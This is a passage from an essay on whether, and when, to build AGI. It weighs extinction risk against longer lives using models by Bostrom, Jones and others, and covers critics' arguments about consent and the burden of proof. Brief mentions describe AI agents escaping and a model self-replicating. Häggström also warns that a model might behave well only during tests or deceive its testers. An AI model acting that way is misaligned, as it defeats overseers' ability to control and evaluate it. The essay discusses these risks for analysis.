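When γ is 2, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of only about 7%, because well-being has a ceiling if γ is above 1, and people in a rich country are already close to it. In Jones's model, the future without AI is worth about 325 years of present consumption per person, after discounting. Infinite consumption would raise this only to 350, so the highest risk it justifies is 25/350, or 7.1%.

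Longer life raises the ceiling because people have more years to enjoy being near the maximum. If they live for 200 years instead of 100, the best possible future is worth about 467 instead of 350, and the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/467, or about 30%. Jones describes longer life and the risk of extinction as "in the same units", since one adds years of life and the other takes them away. With Bostrom's 1,400-year lives, the limit in Jones's model would be about 50%. That is still far below 97%, mainly because Jones discounts the future.

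Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach much lower limits for an AI that brings growth but doesn't lengthen lives. With growth of 30% a year and a discount rate of 3%, they find that society should accept a risk of immediate extinction of up to 45% if γ is 1, but only 0.28% if γ is 1.5 and about 0.001% if γ is 2. They prefer values above 1, which fit most studies of how people treat risk.

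But their lowest figures are hard to believe. Their results fit a world in which people today consume about 47,000 times what they need to survive, so close to the ceiling on well-being that becoming richer would barely help them. If present consumption were 50 times subsistence, the same equations would give limits of about 9% and 1%. These are similar to Jones's figures, which he ties to what people seem willing to pay for safety. So if AGI brought only wealth, and well-being has a ceiling, a risk of more than a few percent would be too high. Amodei's 25% would be acceptable only if AGI also made lives much longer, and in Jones's model, 200-year lives would only just justify it.

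### How much to spend on reducing the risk

A risk worth taking may still be worth reducing. The heart patient may be right to have the operation at a 25% risk of death, but he would be foolish to refuse a safer anaesthetic because it cost a little more. In a later paper Jones therefore assumes AI will be developed and works out how much to spend on making it safer.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, to limit a disease that killed about 0.3% of people. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per head. The argument holds even for people who care only about their own lives, and not about other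 people or future generations.

How much society should spend depends on how much safety the money would buy. Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction that arrives ten years from now. At most half of that risk is avoidable, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He also varied these assumptions in ten million simulations, and the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. In about a third of the simulations it was zero, usually because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

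The 15.8% figure is not precise enough to take literally. It would come to more than $4 trillion a year in the United States, and there are not nearly enough alignment researchers to use that much money. The assumption that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable risk is also a guess. But spending at least 1% of GDP a year was best in about two thirds of the simulations, so the main conclusion does not depend on the exact figure. It also applies to people who are eager to build AGI, because the more someone expects to gain from AGI, the more they should spend to survive its arrival. Jones notes that AI laboratories' actions have huge effects on people outside them, so the companies have too little reason to spend this money themselves. He suggests that governments might tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

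In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They criticise the argument from longtermism, the view that the long-run future matters enormously, because it would justify reducing the risk even if people alive today had to make extreme sacrifices. They conclude that democratic governments cannot base their policy on that argument.

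### Counting future generations

Bostrom's calculation counts only people now alive, as the person-affecting view requires. The impersonal view also counts everyone who would never be born if humanity went extinct, perhaps trillions of people. But humanity might also lose most of its future by never building AGI, because something else might destroy it first or because it might never achieve much on its own. So even if no benefit to the present generation could justify a small risk of extinction, the benefit to future generations might.

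Let F₁ be the value of the whole future if AGI goes well, and F₀ its value if nobody ever builds AGI. If catastrophe leaves a future of no value, building AGI is better when

(1 − x) × F₁ > F₀, which means x < 1 − F₀/F₁.

This is Bostrom's formula with the future of humanity in place of one person's life. The highest acceptable risk does not depend on the absolute size of the future, because making both futures a billion times larger would leave F₀/F₁ unchanged.

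The acceptable risk depends on how well humanity would do without AGI. Someone who expects it to survive, spread and prosper almost as much as it would with AGI might put F₀ at 95% of F₁, and should accept a risk of at most 5%. Someone who expects nuclear war or engineered diseases to end civilisation before long might put F₀ at 10% of F₁, and should accept a risk of up to 90%. Even small yearly dangers have a large effect on the acceptable risk. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of dying out each year, it will last about 1,000 years on average. If aligned AGI reduced this chance to 0.01%, humanity would last about 10,000 years on average, and on that basis alone a 90% risk would be acceptable.

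Humanity has existed for roughly 300,000 years but has had nuclear weapons for only about 80 of them, so its past survival is little evidence about F₀. The impersonal answer is therefore very uncertain. It also depends on a comparison with never building AGI, an option that few people who take this view recommend. Bostrom argued in 2003 for a long delay, not for refusing to build it.

Jones finds something similar when he gives future generations more weight. If AI brings infinite consumption but does not lengthen lives, the highest acceptable risk falls towards zero as the discount rate falls. When γ is 2 and the rate is very low, the limit is about 3%. But if AI also doubles life expectancy, the limit rises to 91%, because all future generations would live longer. The 91% is probably too high, because Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so longer lives also make the population grow faster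 for ever. In a simpler example, he assumes that the same number of people are born each year and does not discount the future. Doubling lifespans then justifies a risk of up to 50%.

Discounting can also give the loss of future generations very little weight. In one of Growiec and Prettner's models, building AGI makes humanity much richer but certain to die out eventually. With a 3% discount rate and γ at 1.5, society should accept this trade as long as extinction is at least 196 years away. Without discounting, no delay would be long enough, because humanity would be giving up an infinite future for a finite one. People who accept the impersonal view usually reject such discounting, since they see no reason why a life should matter less because it comes later.

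The formula changes again if an AI that replaced humanity could have valuable experiences, a possibility that Decker mentions. Suppose that humanity would do 80% as well without AGI as with it. The highest acceptable risk is then 20% if a future without humans is worth nothing, but 40% if it is worth half as much as a good human future. This is a weak reason to accept more risk, because nobody knows whether such an AI would be conscious or have a good life, and its experiences would not help the people who died.

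People can care about humanity's survival without holding the impersonal view. Many want their grandchildren to live, or the things they have worked for to last. Suppose someone values humanity's survival as much as 100 years of their own life. If AGI added 20 years to the 40 they have left, the highest risk they should accept would be 1 − 140/160, or 12.5%, instead of the 33% if they cared only about their own life. If it gave them 1,400 years, the limit would still be 91%. Bostrom acknowledges that people care about their families, but he thinks concern for children and concern for ageing parents roughly cancel out. This may be true when choosing the best launch date, but it is less convincing when the choice could kill every family at once.

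### Is the promised lifespan credible?

Even a lifespan of 200 years, rather than 1,400, would justify an 80% risk if all years count equally. The exact lifespan matters much less than whether AGI would cure ageing at all, and whether it would do so in time for people alive today. Amodei is hopeful on both points, but his forecasts are partly guesswork. Researchers would also have to test any treatment on people, and governments or companies would have to deliver it to billions.

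The calculation can include this doubt. Suppose that AGI that does not kill everyone has a 10% chance of giving people 1,400 years of life and otherwise gives them 60. The average is 194 years, and the highest acceptable risk is 79%. With only a 1% chance of the very long life, the limit is still 46%, compared with 33% with no chance of it. Very long lives can therefore dominate the result even when very unlikely, which is a good reason to distrust it. If the value of a life grows with the square root of its length, the limits for the 10% and 1% chances fall to 41% and 21%. Defenders of AGI can fairly reply that a limit of 18% or 21% is still higher than many researchers' estimates of the risk, but a case based on those limits is much less secure than one based on 97%.

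The comparison also assumes that medicine without AGI will make little progress. Bostrom recognises that an independent breakthrough against ageing would greatly weaken the reasons for haste. If narrower AI tools and ordinary research gave people 700 years, AGI that gave them 1,400 would justify a risk of at most 50%. If those tools and research gave people the full 1,400 years, longer life would not justify any risk.

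### Can utopia come without the risk of catastrophe?

Jones points out that AI seems most likely to threaten humanity in the same circumstances where it could greatly raise living standards, so it would be a mistake to combine the chances of utopia and catastrophe as if they were unrelated.

The limits therefore apply to the risk if someone builds powerful AI, not to the overall risk, which is lower because it includes cases in which nobody gets the benefits. Bostrom's x is a conditional risk, but the answers in the 2023 survey of AI researchers are not. Suppose the overall risk is 10%, there is a 50% chance that AI becomes powerful enough to cure ageing or kill everyone, and it can cause catastrophe only in that case. The risk to compare with Bostrom's limit is then 20%.

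Bostrom's model also has only two outcomes, very long life and immediate death. A misaligned AI might take control without killing everyone, so he thinks the acceptable risk of misalignment could be higher than 97%. But survival under such an AI, or under a dictator who controlled an AI, could be worse than death. If the bad outcome were as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the highest acceptable risk would be about 49%. Anyone who thinks such outcomes are at all likely has reason to be very cautious about Bostrom's figure.

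### Does expected value work when there is no second chance?

All these calculations use expected value, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. This makes sense for an insurance company, whose good and bad luck balance out over thousands of policies. But humanity has only one future, and extinction would leave nobody to learn from the mistake. If a civilisation took five gambles, each with a 20% chance of extinction, it would have about a one in three chance of surviving them all, even if each one looked worth taking.

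Defenders of AGI have good replies. Without AGI, people would keep dying of ageing, which is irreversible too, so a rule against ever taking irreversible risks would not require refusing AGI. Decker adds that people already put others at risk whenever they drive to work or spread an infection. AGI also might not be one gamble in a long series. If aligned superintelligence protected humanity from its other dangers, as Bostrom hopes, it might be the last great gamble humanity had to take. And people who use expected value need not be reckless, since they can give less weight to very long lives and great wealth, as Jones and Bostrom both do.

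These replies work better for individuals than for humanity. Jones's model treats the certain death of 10% of people and a 10% chance that everyone dies as equally bad, because each person faces the same danger. He acknowledges that many people disagree, and that their view would lead to lower limits on acceptable risk. If 10% of people died, the survivors could have children, rebuild and remember the dead, but nobody could do so after extinction. Growiec and Prettner argue that evolution may have made people more willing to risk their own deaths than the end of their group, since a group can replace individuals but not itself.

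Someone who cares only about people now alive may dismiss this as an instinct, because it makes no difference to the dead whether anyone survives them. But most people seem to care what happens after they die, and for them extinction is more irreversible than going without AGI. Without AGI, everyone now alive will probably die within about a century, but humanity may survive and could still decide to build AGI later, which it couldn't do after extinction.

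## How long would it be worth delaying AGI?

Someone who thinks the benefits of AGI justify its risk still has to decide when to build it. Each year of delay gives researchers more time to make AGI safer, but about 62 million people die in that year, and AGI might have saved many of them. The best date depends mainly on how fast the risk falls and on whose lives count.

### A rule for people now alive

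Suppose that you want to live until AGI arrives and then survive its arrival. Let p be the chance that AGI would cause a catastrophe if someone launched it today, d your chance of dying from something else in the next year, and Δ the amount by which a year of safety research would lower p. Your chance of reaching the good outcome is 1 − p if the launch happens today, and (1 − d)(1 − p + Δ) if it happens in a year. When d and Δ are small, waiting gives you the better chance if

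Δ / (1 − p) > d.

Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as the yearly fall in the risk, divided by the chance of a good outcome, is greater than the yearly death rate.

About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If the risk of catastrophe from AGI is 20%, a year's delay is worthwhile when it lowers that risk by more than 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6 percentage points. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill about 8.2 billion people, so making it 0.6 points less likely would save about 50 million lives on average. A year's delay would lose about the same number, because 62 million people die each year and AGI would have had an 80% chance of saving them. Cures might take years to develop after AGI arrives, but this hardly changes the number of lives lost, since delaying AGI by a year would delay the cures by a year too.

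The rule omits the value of the ordinary year that people live through while they wait. If people would live another 1,400 years after AGI, counting that year lowers the threshold only from 0.6 to about 0.53 points. The rule also counts only the risk reduction from the next year, so it would exclude a research programme that achieved nothing in its first year and halved the risk in its fifth. It assumes that AGI would prevent every ordinary death and that somebody can choose the launch date, and it gives no weight to future generations.

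### Bostrom's estimates of the best delay

Bostrom builds several fuller models of the same choice. In the basic one, people face a constant death rate until AGI is launched, then a single risk that everyone dies. If that doesn't happen, they live another 1,400 years on average. Safety research lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year before launch. At 10% a year, for example, a 20% risk falls to 18% after one year and 16.2% after two. The best launch date is the one that maximizes the life expectancy of people alive today.

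His equations imply that the launch should happen once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before AGI, m₁ is the rate after it, and r is the speed of safety progress, equal to −ln(1 − g) if the risk falls by a proportion g each year. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400, to match the life expectancies in his simpler comparison of AGI now with no AGI at all. With progress of 10% a year, the launch should happen when the risk reaches 18.6%. It takes eight months to get there from 20%, and more than nine years from 50%.

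| Yearly safety progress | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

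The longest delays are worthwhile when the risk is high and falls slowly. If safety improves very quickly, researchers soon finish most of the work, and if it hardly improves at all, people grow older while waiting for little gain in safety. At a 99% risk and progress of 0.1% a year, the best delay is 58 years.

Bostrom then changes how much future years are worth. With a 3% discount rate, the centuries after AGI count for much less but the danger of dying soon does not, so it is better to wait longer. If life after AGI would also be twice as good as life today, waiting becomes less attractive. Discounting can even favour an earlier launch when the difference in quality is large enough, because impatient people do not want to put off the better life. Finally, he assumes that extra years matter less as a life gets longer, which makes people more cautious about risking the years they already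 expect.

| Assumptions | 20% risk, 10% progress | 50% risk, 10% progress | 50% risk, 1% progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | Launch now |
| 3% discount | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29 years |
| 3% discount, life after AGI twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | Launch now |
| The same, with extra years mattering gradually less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

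The last column shows that no single figure should be taken literally. Discounting future years by 3% changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years, and assuming a better life after AGI changes it back. But with a 3% discount and safety progress of 10% a year, launching is never the best choice while the risk is above about 34%, however good life after AGI would be. Once that life is good enough, people care mostly about surviving to reach it, and a safer launch improves their chances.

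Launching on the best date can still be very dangerous. Under the assumptions in the table's last row, if the risk starts at 50% and progress is 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk is still 20.6%. If progress is 50% a year, the risk at launch is about 4%. These dates are best only for someone who accepts that very long lives can justify a one in five chance of killing everyone.

### The death rate in the models

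The delays are short partly because the models overestimate how many people will die in the early years. A death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% a year, gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but it would mean about 200 million deaths next year, more than three times the real number. Few people alive today will die in the next five years, and most will die several decades from now, so far fewer people would die during a short delay than the models suggest.

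Using a death rate of 0.75% in Bostrom's basic formula raises the best delay from eight months to about 11 years, if the initial risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year. The risk at launch drops from 18.6% to about 6%. This delay is a little too long, because people now alive would age during those 11 years and die at a rising rate. A constant death rate of 1% gives a delay of between eight and nine years, which is probably more accurate. The correction matters less if people are impatient for a better life. If they discount future years by 3% and life after AGI is twice as good, using 0.75% changes the best choice from an immediate launch to a delay of about two and a half years.

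Better medicine would make waiting even less dangerous. If ordinary research or narrow AI tools halved the death rate, a one-year delay would be worthwhile even if it lowered a 20% risk from AGI by only 0.3 percentage points. In a more dramatic example from Bostrom, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. It might then be best for them to launch AGI in 50 years, because they would be no more likely to die during that wait than in ten years now.

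Commenters on Bostrom's paper complained that he models the speed of safety progress in detail but never estimates how likely a longevity breakthrough is. The complaint is fair, because his main tables assume that medicine does not improve. He replied that longevity research has made slow progress, but that AI might speed it up before full superintelligence arrives. He sees this as another reason to put any pause as late as possible. The same AI could also make the world more dangerous while people wait, for instance by helping terrorists make new biological weapons, and a long delay would then lead to more deaths.

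### Quickly to AGI, slowly to its release

In the models so far, safety improves at a steady pace. Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest just after AGI exists, when they can examine the real system and use it in their work. His fuller model therefore separates the time before anyone can build AGI from the time between building it and deploying it widely. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about three and a half months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five more years and 2% a year after that. At these rates, a 20% risk would drop to about 14% in the first few months and to about 10.5% a year later, but another five years would lower it only to about 8%.

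Suppose that AGI is five years away and that safety improves by 5% a year until then. If the risk today is 20%, the best plan is to hold AGI back for nine months after it exists. The best wait is 1.3 years if the risk is 50%, and 2.2 years if it is 80%.

Bostrom also asks what would happen if people could bring AGI forward. At a risk of 20% or 50%, the best plan is then to build AGI at once instead of waiting five years, and hold it back for 1.3 years. Five years of research without AGI would lower the risk by 23%, while less than four months of research with it would lower it by 30%. At a risk of 80%, it is better not to hurry. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then be ready to slow down before they deploy it at scale.

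His advice to hurry depends on this burst of safety progress, which he assumes rather than measures. It also depends on developers being able to stop before release. A company that raced to AGI and then released it at once, because a rival was about to do the same, would have given up years of safety research for nothing. In the model, all the danger comes at launch and none comes while the AGI is being studied. If a misaligned AGI could escape as OpenAI's agents did, studying it for months would also be dangerous, and it would be safer to do more of the research before building it.

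Testing could make a delay more useful. In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and researchers run a test each time they lower the risk by another fifth. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk. In the example with AGI five years away, testing raises the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In some other cases, testing shortens the wait, because a system that keeps passing is probably safe enough to use. Deciding in advance what evidence would justify a launch is therefore better than setting a number of years, but only if the people in charge would hold back a system that failed.

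### What people want besides a long life

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom for counting only people now alive and for measuring what is good for them without asking what they prefer. He expects most people would think it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Häggström regards it as paternalism to answer that people misunderstand their own interests, and he rejects such paternalism when it might mean accepting a 95% chance that everyone dies. He also objects that Bostrom says nothing about whether people consent to the risk.

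Häggström's guess about public opinion is plausible, but he offers no survey to support it. People might also refuse the bargain because they doubt they would get the thousand years, not because they would not want them. His other point is harder to answer, because the model leaves out people's wish for their children and humanity to survive.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, made a related objection in the comments on Bostrom's paper. If earlier generations had reasoned this way, he argued, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Maximizing average lifespan can indeed favor such gambles. A potion with a 5% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life and a 95% chance of killing them all would offer 70 years on average, more than the 40 they have left, but few people would think it right for a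 medieval king to give it to the whole world.

Bostrom replied to his critics that he sees this moral view as only one part of a more complicated view, and that he thinks it useful to work out what each part implies. Examining the parts separately is a reasonable way to do philosophy. But although Bostrom writes that the paper does not support any particular policy, it goes on to offer practical advice. Häggström also blames him for publishing this analysis first and leaving future generations for later.

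Even a modest concern for later generations makes the best delay in Bostrom's basic model much longer. Another commenter supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to make humanity's future safer. With a 20% initial risk that falls by 10% a year, the delay grew from eight months to 11 years. People's life expectancy fell from 1,120 to 1,008 years, and the risk at launch fell from about 19% to about 6%. The commenter kept Bostrom's 2.5% death rate, so the longer delay does not come from assuming a lower one.

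### The case for a very long delay

Bostrom himself made the best-known argument for putting safety before speed, in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10 trillion stars, and supposed that 10 billion people could live around each. Every second of delay in settling these stars would then mean losing more than 10 trillion potential lives. But because galaxies last for billions of years, a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction would lose all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, 1% of it is 10 million years. A utilitarian who counts all future lives should therefore accept a delay of more than 10 million years to lower existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential) by one percentage point.

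This is the longest delay that such a utilitarian should accept for one percentage point of safety, and the best delay would be much shorter. Suppose again that the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Each year of delay loses a billionth of the future's value, and after about 160 years the risk would be so low that another year's progress would save less than that. Other dangers shorten the best delay further. If humanity has a 0.1% chance each year of destroying itself in some other way, and AGI would end that danger, the best delay is about 29 years and the risk from AGI at launch is just under 1%.

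The same marginal rule applies here, with humanity's yearly chance of dying out in place of a person's yearly chance of dying. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) finds that risks of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity to take. People who care only about their own survival should accept much higher risks, and Binder concludes that spreading safety techniques may not always make the world safer. For example, a technique that lowered the risk from 50% to 15% might persuade a selfish developer to launch when humanity would do better to wait.

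Bostrom's two papers give different advice because they consider the interests of different people. In 2003 he noted that someone who cares only about existing people must balance safety against speed, since those people have to live long enough to benefit. The 2026 paper works out that balance in detail. It doesn't retract the earlier argument, because it leaves the impersonal view, which also counts people who might exist in the future, for later work.

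### Does the case for delay depend on favouring humans?

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who supports faster development, argues that the usual long-termist case for delay is less utilitarian than it looks. An asteroid that wiped out all complex life would leave a future without value, but AI systems that killed or disempowered humanity might build their own civilisation across the galaxy. A utilitarian who counts the welfare of every conscious being equally has no reason to prefer humans to machines simply for being human. On this argument, extinction by AI would be certain to destroy the human species but not the value of the future, and people who would delay AGI for centuries to prevent it are showing a preference for their own species.

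Barnett accepts that human extinction would be terrible for the people who died. He thinks delay makes sense for people now alive if the risk is very high, say above 50%, but that they would be better off with speed if it is below about 15%, because they need the medical advances soon. He also accepts that there could be a utilitarian case for delay if its supporters showed that the AI systems would not be conscious, or would create enormous suffering, but he complains that they seldom give evidence for either claim.

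One reply is that nobody knows whether AI systems would be conscious or have good lives. Barnett answers that a civilisation of AI systems could be much better than ours as well as worse. But this uncertainty is a reason to wait. If a century's delay loses almost nothing of value by utilitarian standards, it makes sense to use the century to find out whether AI systems can be happy before letting them take over.

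Barnett's argument also needs the AI future to be almost exactly as good as the human one, or better. If it were 90% as good, replacing humanity would lose a tenth of the future's value. Lowering the chance of this by one percentage point would still be worth a delay of about a million years, compared with 10 million if the AI future had no value. Giving an AI civilisation some value therefore hardly weakens the case for a delay of a few decades.

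Other defenders of delay accept this criticism. They value human relationships, culture and the survival of their descendants, and do not want to trade them for an equal amount of pleasure somewhere else. Barnett is right that this is not strict utilitarianism, but most people are not strict utilitarians, and that does not make their preference for humanity's survival less legitimate. His argument works best against people who dismiss the deaths caused by delay by citing the enormous number of future lives, without asking whether those lives have to be human.

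### Who gains and who loses from delay

The marginal rule gives different answers for different people. The table assumes a 20% risk of catastrophe, and its last row uses the illustrative 0.1% chance that humanity will destroy itself in some other way.

| Whose interests | Yearly chance of dying | Fall in the risk that would justify a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| A patient with an even chance of surviving the year | 50% | No possible fall would be enough |
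| Someone aged about 80 in a rich country | About 5% | About 4 points |
| The average person alive today | 0.75% | 0.6 points |
| A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country | 0.07% | 0.06 points |
| Future generations | 0.1% for humanity as a whole | 0.08 points |

Old and sick people lose most from delay. For the patient in the first row, waiting a year would not be worth it even if research in that time removed the danger completely, because the patient has a 50% chance of living to see the safe AGI and an 80% chance of surviving a dangerous one today. Old and sick people might still choose delay for the sake of their grandchildren.

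Healthy young people gain from almost any delay that makes AGI safer, as long as it ends before they grow old. They have decades of ordinary life to lose in a catastrophe, and they have time to wait for better odds. Bostrom warns that if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group of leaders may prefer to put AGI off for a few more decades, and the delay may never end.

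Many people think policies should give extra weight to the worst off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, since old, ill or poor people have less to lose and less time to wait. Life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years higher in the richest countries than in the poorest. Poor countries have younger populations, which narrows the gap in remaining years of life, but their people still have fewer years left on average.

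This argument has two problems. First, the poor would gain from an early launch only if the cures reached them, and expensive treatments often reach them last. Second, a catastrophe would create victims who are worse off than almost anyone alive today. An AGI that killed everyone would kill about two billion children, and a child who dies at five has had far less life than a person who dies of old age at 80. Someone who gives priority to the shortest lives has to count these deaths too, and may want a longer delay than Bostrom does.

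Future people have the most to gain from a safer AGI launch and would lose very little if it came a few decades later, but they would lose a great deal if the delay became permanent and humanity turned out to need AGI to survive its other dangers.

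## Is it permissible for a few developers to impose this risk on everyone?

The best launch date differs from person to person, but whoever launches AGI chooses one date for everybody. The heart patient in Bostrom's comparison can refuse the operation. It would be wrong for a surgeon to operate on someone against their will, even if the operation would probably add decades to their life. A gamble can therefore be good for people on average and still be wrong to impose on them.

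Yet drivers also endanger strangers without their consent. Philosophers who study the ethics of risk try to explain why driving is permissible but secretly testing a drug on neighbours is not.

### When people may put others at risk

The simplest answer is that developers need people's consent. In medicine, informed consent means that patients know the risks and are free to refuse. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006) that this idea does not transfer well to projects that affect many people. If each person affected had a veto, hardly anyone could build a power station or an airport. Without a veto, nobody could opt out, so the term "informed consent" would be misleading.

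In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Hansson proposed that people have a right not to be exposed to danger by others. This right can be overridden only when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the person's advantage. Driving roughly passes this test because, although other people's cars endanger you, you may drive too, and everyone gains from having roads.

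AGI might also work to most people's advantage, but the arrangement is harder to call fair. The developers would die in a catastrophe like everyone else, unlike a factory owner who lives away from the pollution he causes. But Bostrom notes that those who take part in a successful launch might gain disproportionate profits and glory. A farmer in Malawi cannot put the developers at a similar risk in return, and has no say in the rules they follow.

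In *Imposing Risk* (2017), the legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that a risk can wrong people even if it never harms them, because it takes away safe options. Someone who sets traps in a field leaves you fewer places to walk safely, even if you never step on one. People can move away from a chemical plant, but moving would not protect them from a misaligned superintelligence.

Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, ask whether you could justify an action to each affected person individually. They do not let small gains to many people outweigh a terrible loss to one. Johann Frick applies this idea to risk in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). He imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a permanent limp. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1%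 chance of death. A third would protect 999,000 children completely and do nothing for 1,000 others, whom the doctors can already identify.

The second and third vaccines would each lead to about 1,000 deaths. Frick argues that doctors may expose every child to a 0.1% risk of death, since taking that risk is in each child's interest, but may not abandon 1,000 known children who would get nothing in return.

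AGI could be a good bet for each person too. If it gave people 1,400 years of life, it would raise even a newborn's life expectancy of 73 years, as long as the risk of it killing everyone was below about 95%. But if it added only 20 years and the risk was 40%, it would be a good bet for someone with 10 years left but not for someone with 60. The younger person could reasonably object, no matter how large the total gain was.

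Contractualism does not always favour caution, though. Suppose AGI carries a 20% risk today and another year of research would lower it to 18%. Waiting would raise a healthy 20-year-old's chance of reaching the good outcome from 80% to about 82%. For a patient with an even chance of dying within the year, it would lower that chance from 80% to 41%. If contractualists compare people one at a time, the patient has by far the stronger complaint. They could answer that dying people have a strong claim to treatment, but not to treatment that gives everyone else a one in five chance of death. This answer assumes that killing people is worse than failing to save them, which most people believe but many utilitarians deny.

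### Häggström's taxi

Häggström (2025) opens *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* with a scenario in which you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives and a bridge ahead starts to lift. The driver asks whether to try to jump the gap, and you decline because it would save only five minutes and carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5 (OpenAI released it the day after the paper's date).

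Häggström admits that the driver's case differs from Altman's. The passengers know the probability of a crash, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the danger from a new AI model. The stakes are also far greater with AI, since GPT-5 could do much more good than saving five minutes and might kill eight billion people instead of four. And the driver asks the passengers for permission, while Altman has asked few people, if any. Häggström thinks all these differences give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has.

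He is right about permission, but less clearly right about the rest. Higher stakes do not favour restraint if the benefits grow as much as the dangers. For a passenger with 40 years left, a 1% chance of death reduces life expectancy by about five months. Jumping the bridge to save five minutes would therefore be foolish even if the driver were alone, whereas Bostrom's gamble might add centuries to an average life. An unknown probability could turn out lower than people fear as well as higher.

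A fairer comparison would put a passenger having a heart attack in the taxi and the hospital across the bridge. The jump might then save more life than it risked, and it is much less obvious whether the healthy passengers should agree to it, but the driver should still ask them.

Häggström finds a precedent in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. Its physicists wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought this very unlikely and tested the bomb in July 1945, yet a report by three of them, dated 1946, called further work on the subject "highly desirable". Similarly, OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, but that the risks needed more research. OpenAI released GPT-4 anyway. The physicists were in a better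 position than AI developers, who have no comparable theory to the one the physicists used to calculate how far the atmosphere was from igniting.

Häggström would not object to GPT-5 if its chance of ending civilisation were 1 in 10³⁰, since even crossing a street is probably more likely to set off a global disaster. A one in a million chance is harder to judge. It would mean 8,000 deaths on average, but philosophers disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. Including the 10 quadrillion people who might one day live on Earth would raise the average to 10 billion. Häggström leaves them out because he sees little point in arguing about the distant future when AI might kill everyone by 2030.

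The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept from AI. He puts his own at 2%, because he hopes AI could save humanity from other dangers. Häggström gives no figure of his own, but he thinks the present risk is well into double-digit percentages and far too high.

He also warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release had a 2% chance of causing extinction, humanity would probably be extinct after 35 releases. To keep the total at 2%, each of the 35 could carry a risk of only about 0.06%. This calculation assumes the risks are independent. The total could be lower if developers learned from each model how to make the next one safer, but the limit would still have to cover everything the industry does.

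Häggström agrees with Hansson that giving everyone a veto would stop nearly all technological progress. But he still thinks the companies need the population's democratic consent, because they expect to transform work and the rest of society even if nothing goes wrong. That would take elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it. In his 2026 reply to Bostrom, Häggström asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's people.

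Häggström then argues that developers' safety tests cannot justify the risk. Testers can never try every situation, a clever model might behave well only during the tests, and a manipulative one might deceive the testers. He concludes that it is morally impermissible for the companies to keep building more powerful AI without meaningful guarantees that it will not kill everyone. He considers several reasons they do it, including market pressure and the thought that someone else would build it anyway, but says these do not automatically excuse it.

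### Who has to prove their case?

Nobody can currently prove that superintelligence would destroy humanity or that it would not, so the answer depends largely on who has to provide the evidence. Häggström thinks developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a model. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, argues similarly in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that the case for danger is plausible and the stakes are so high that people need very strong evidence to dismiss it.

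He also points out that the companies keep the profits while everyone shares the danger. One precedent he cites is thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. American law now puts the burden on companies to show that a new drug is safe and effective before they sell it.

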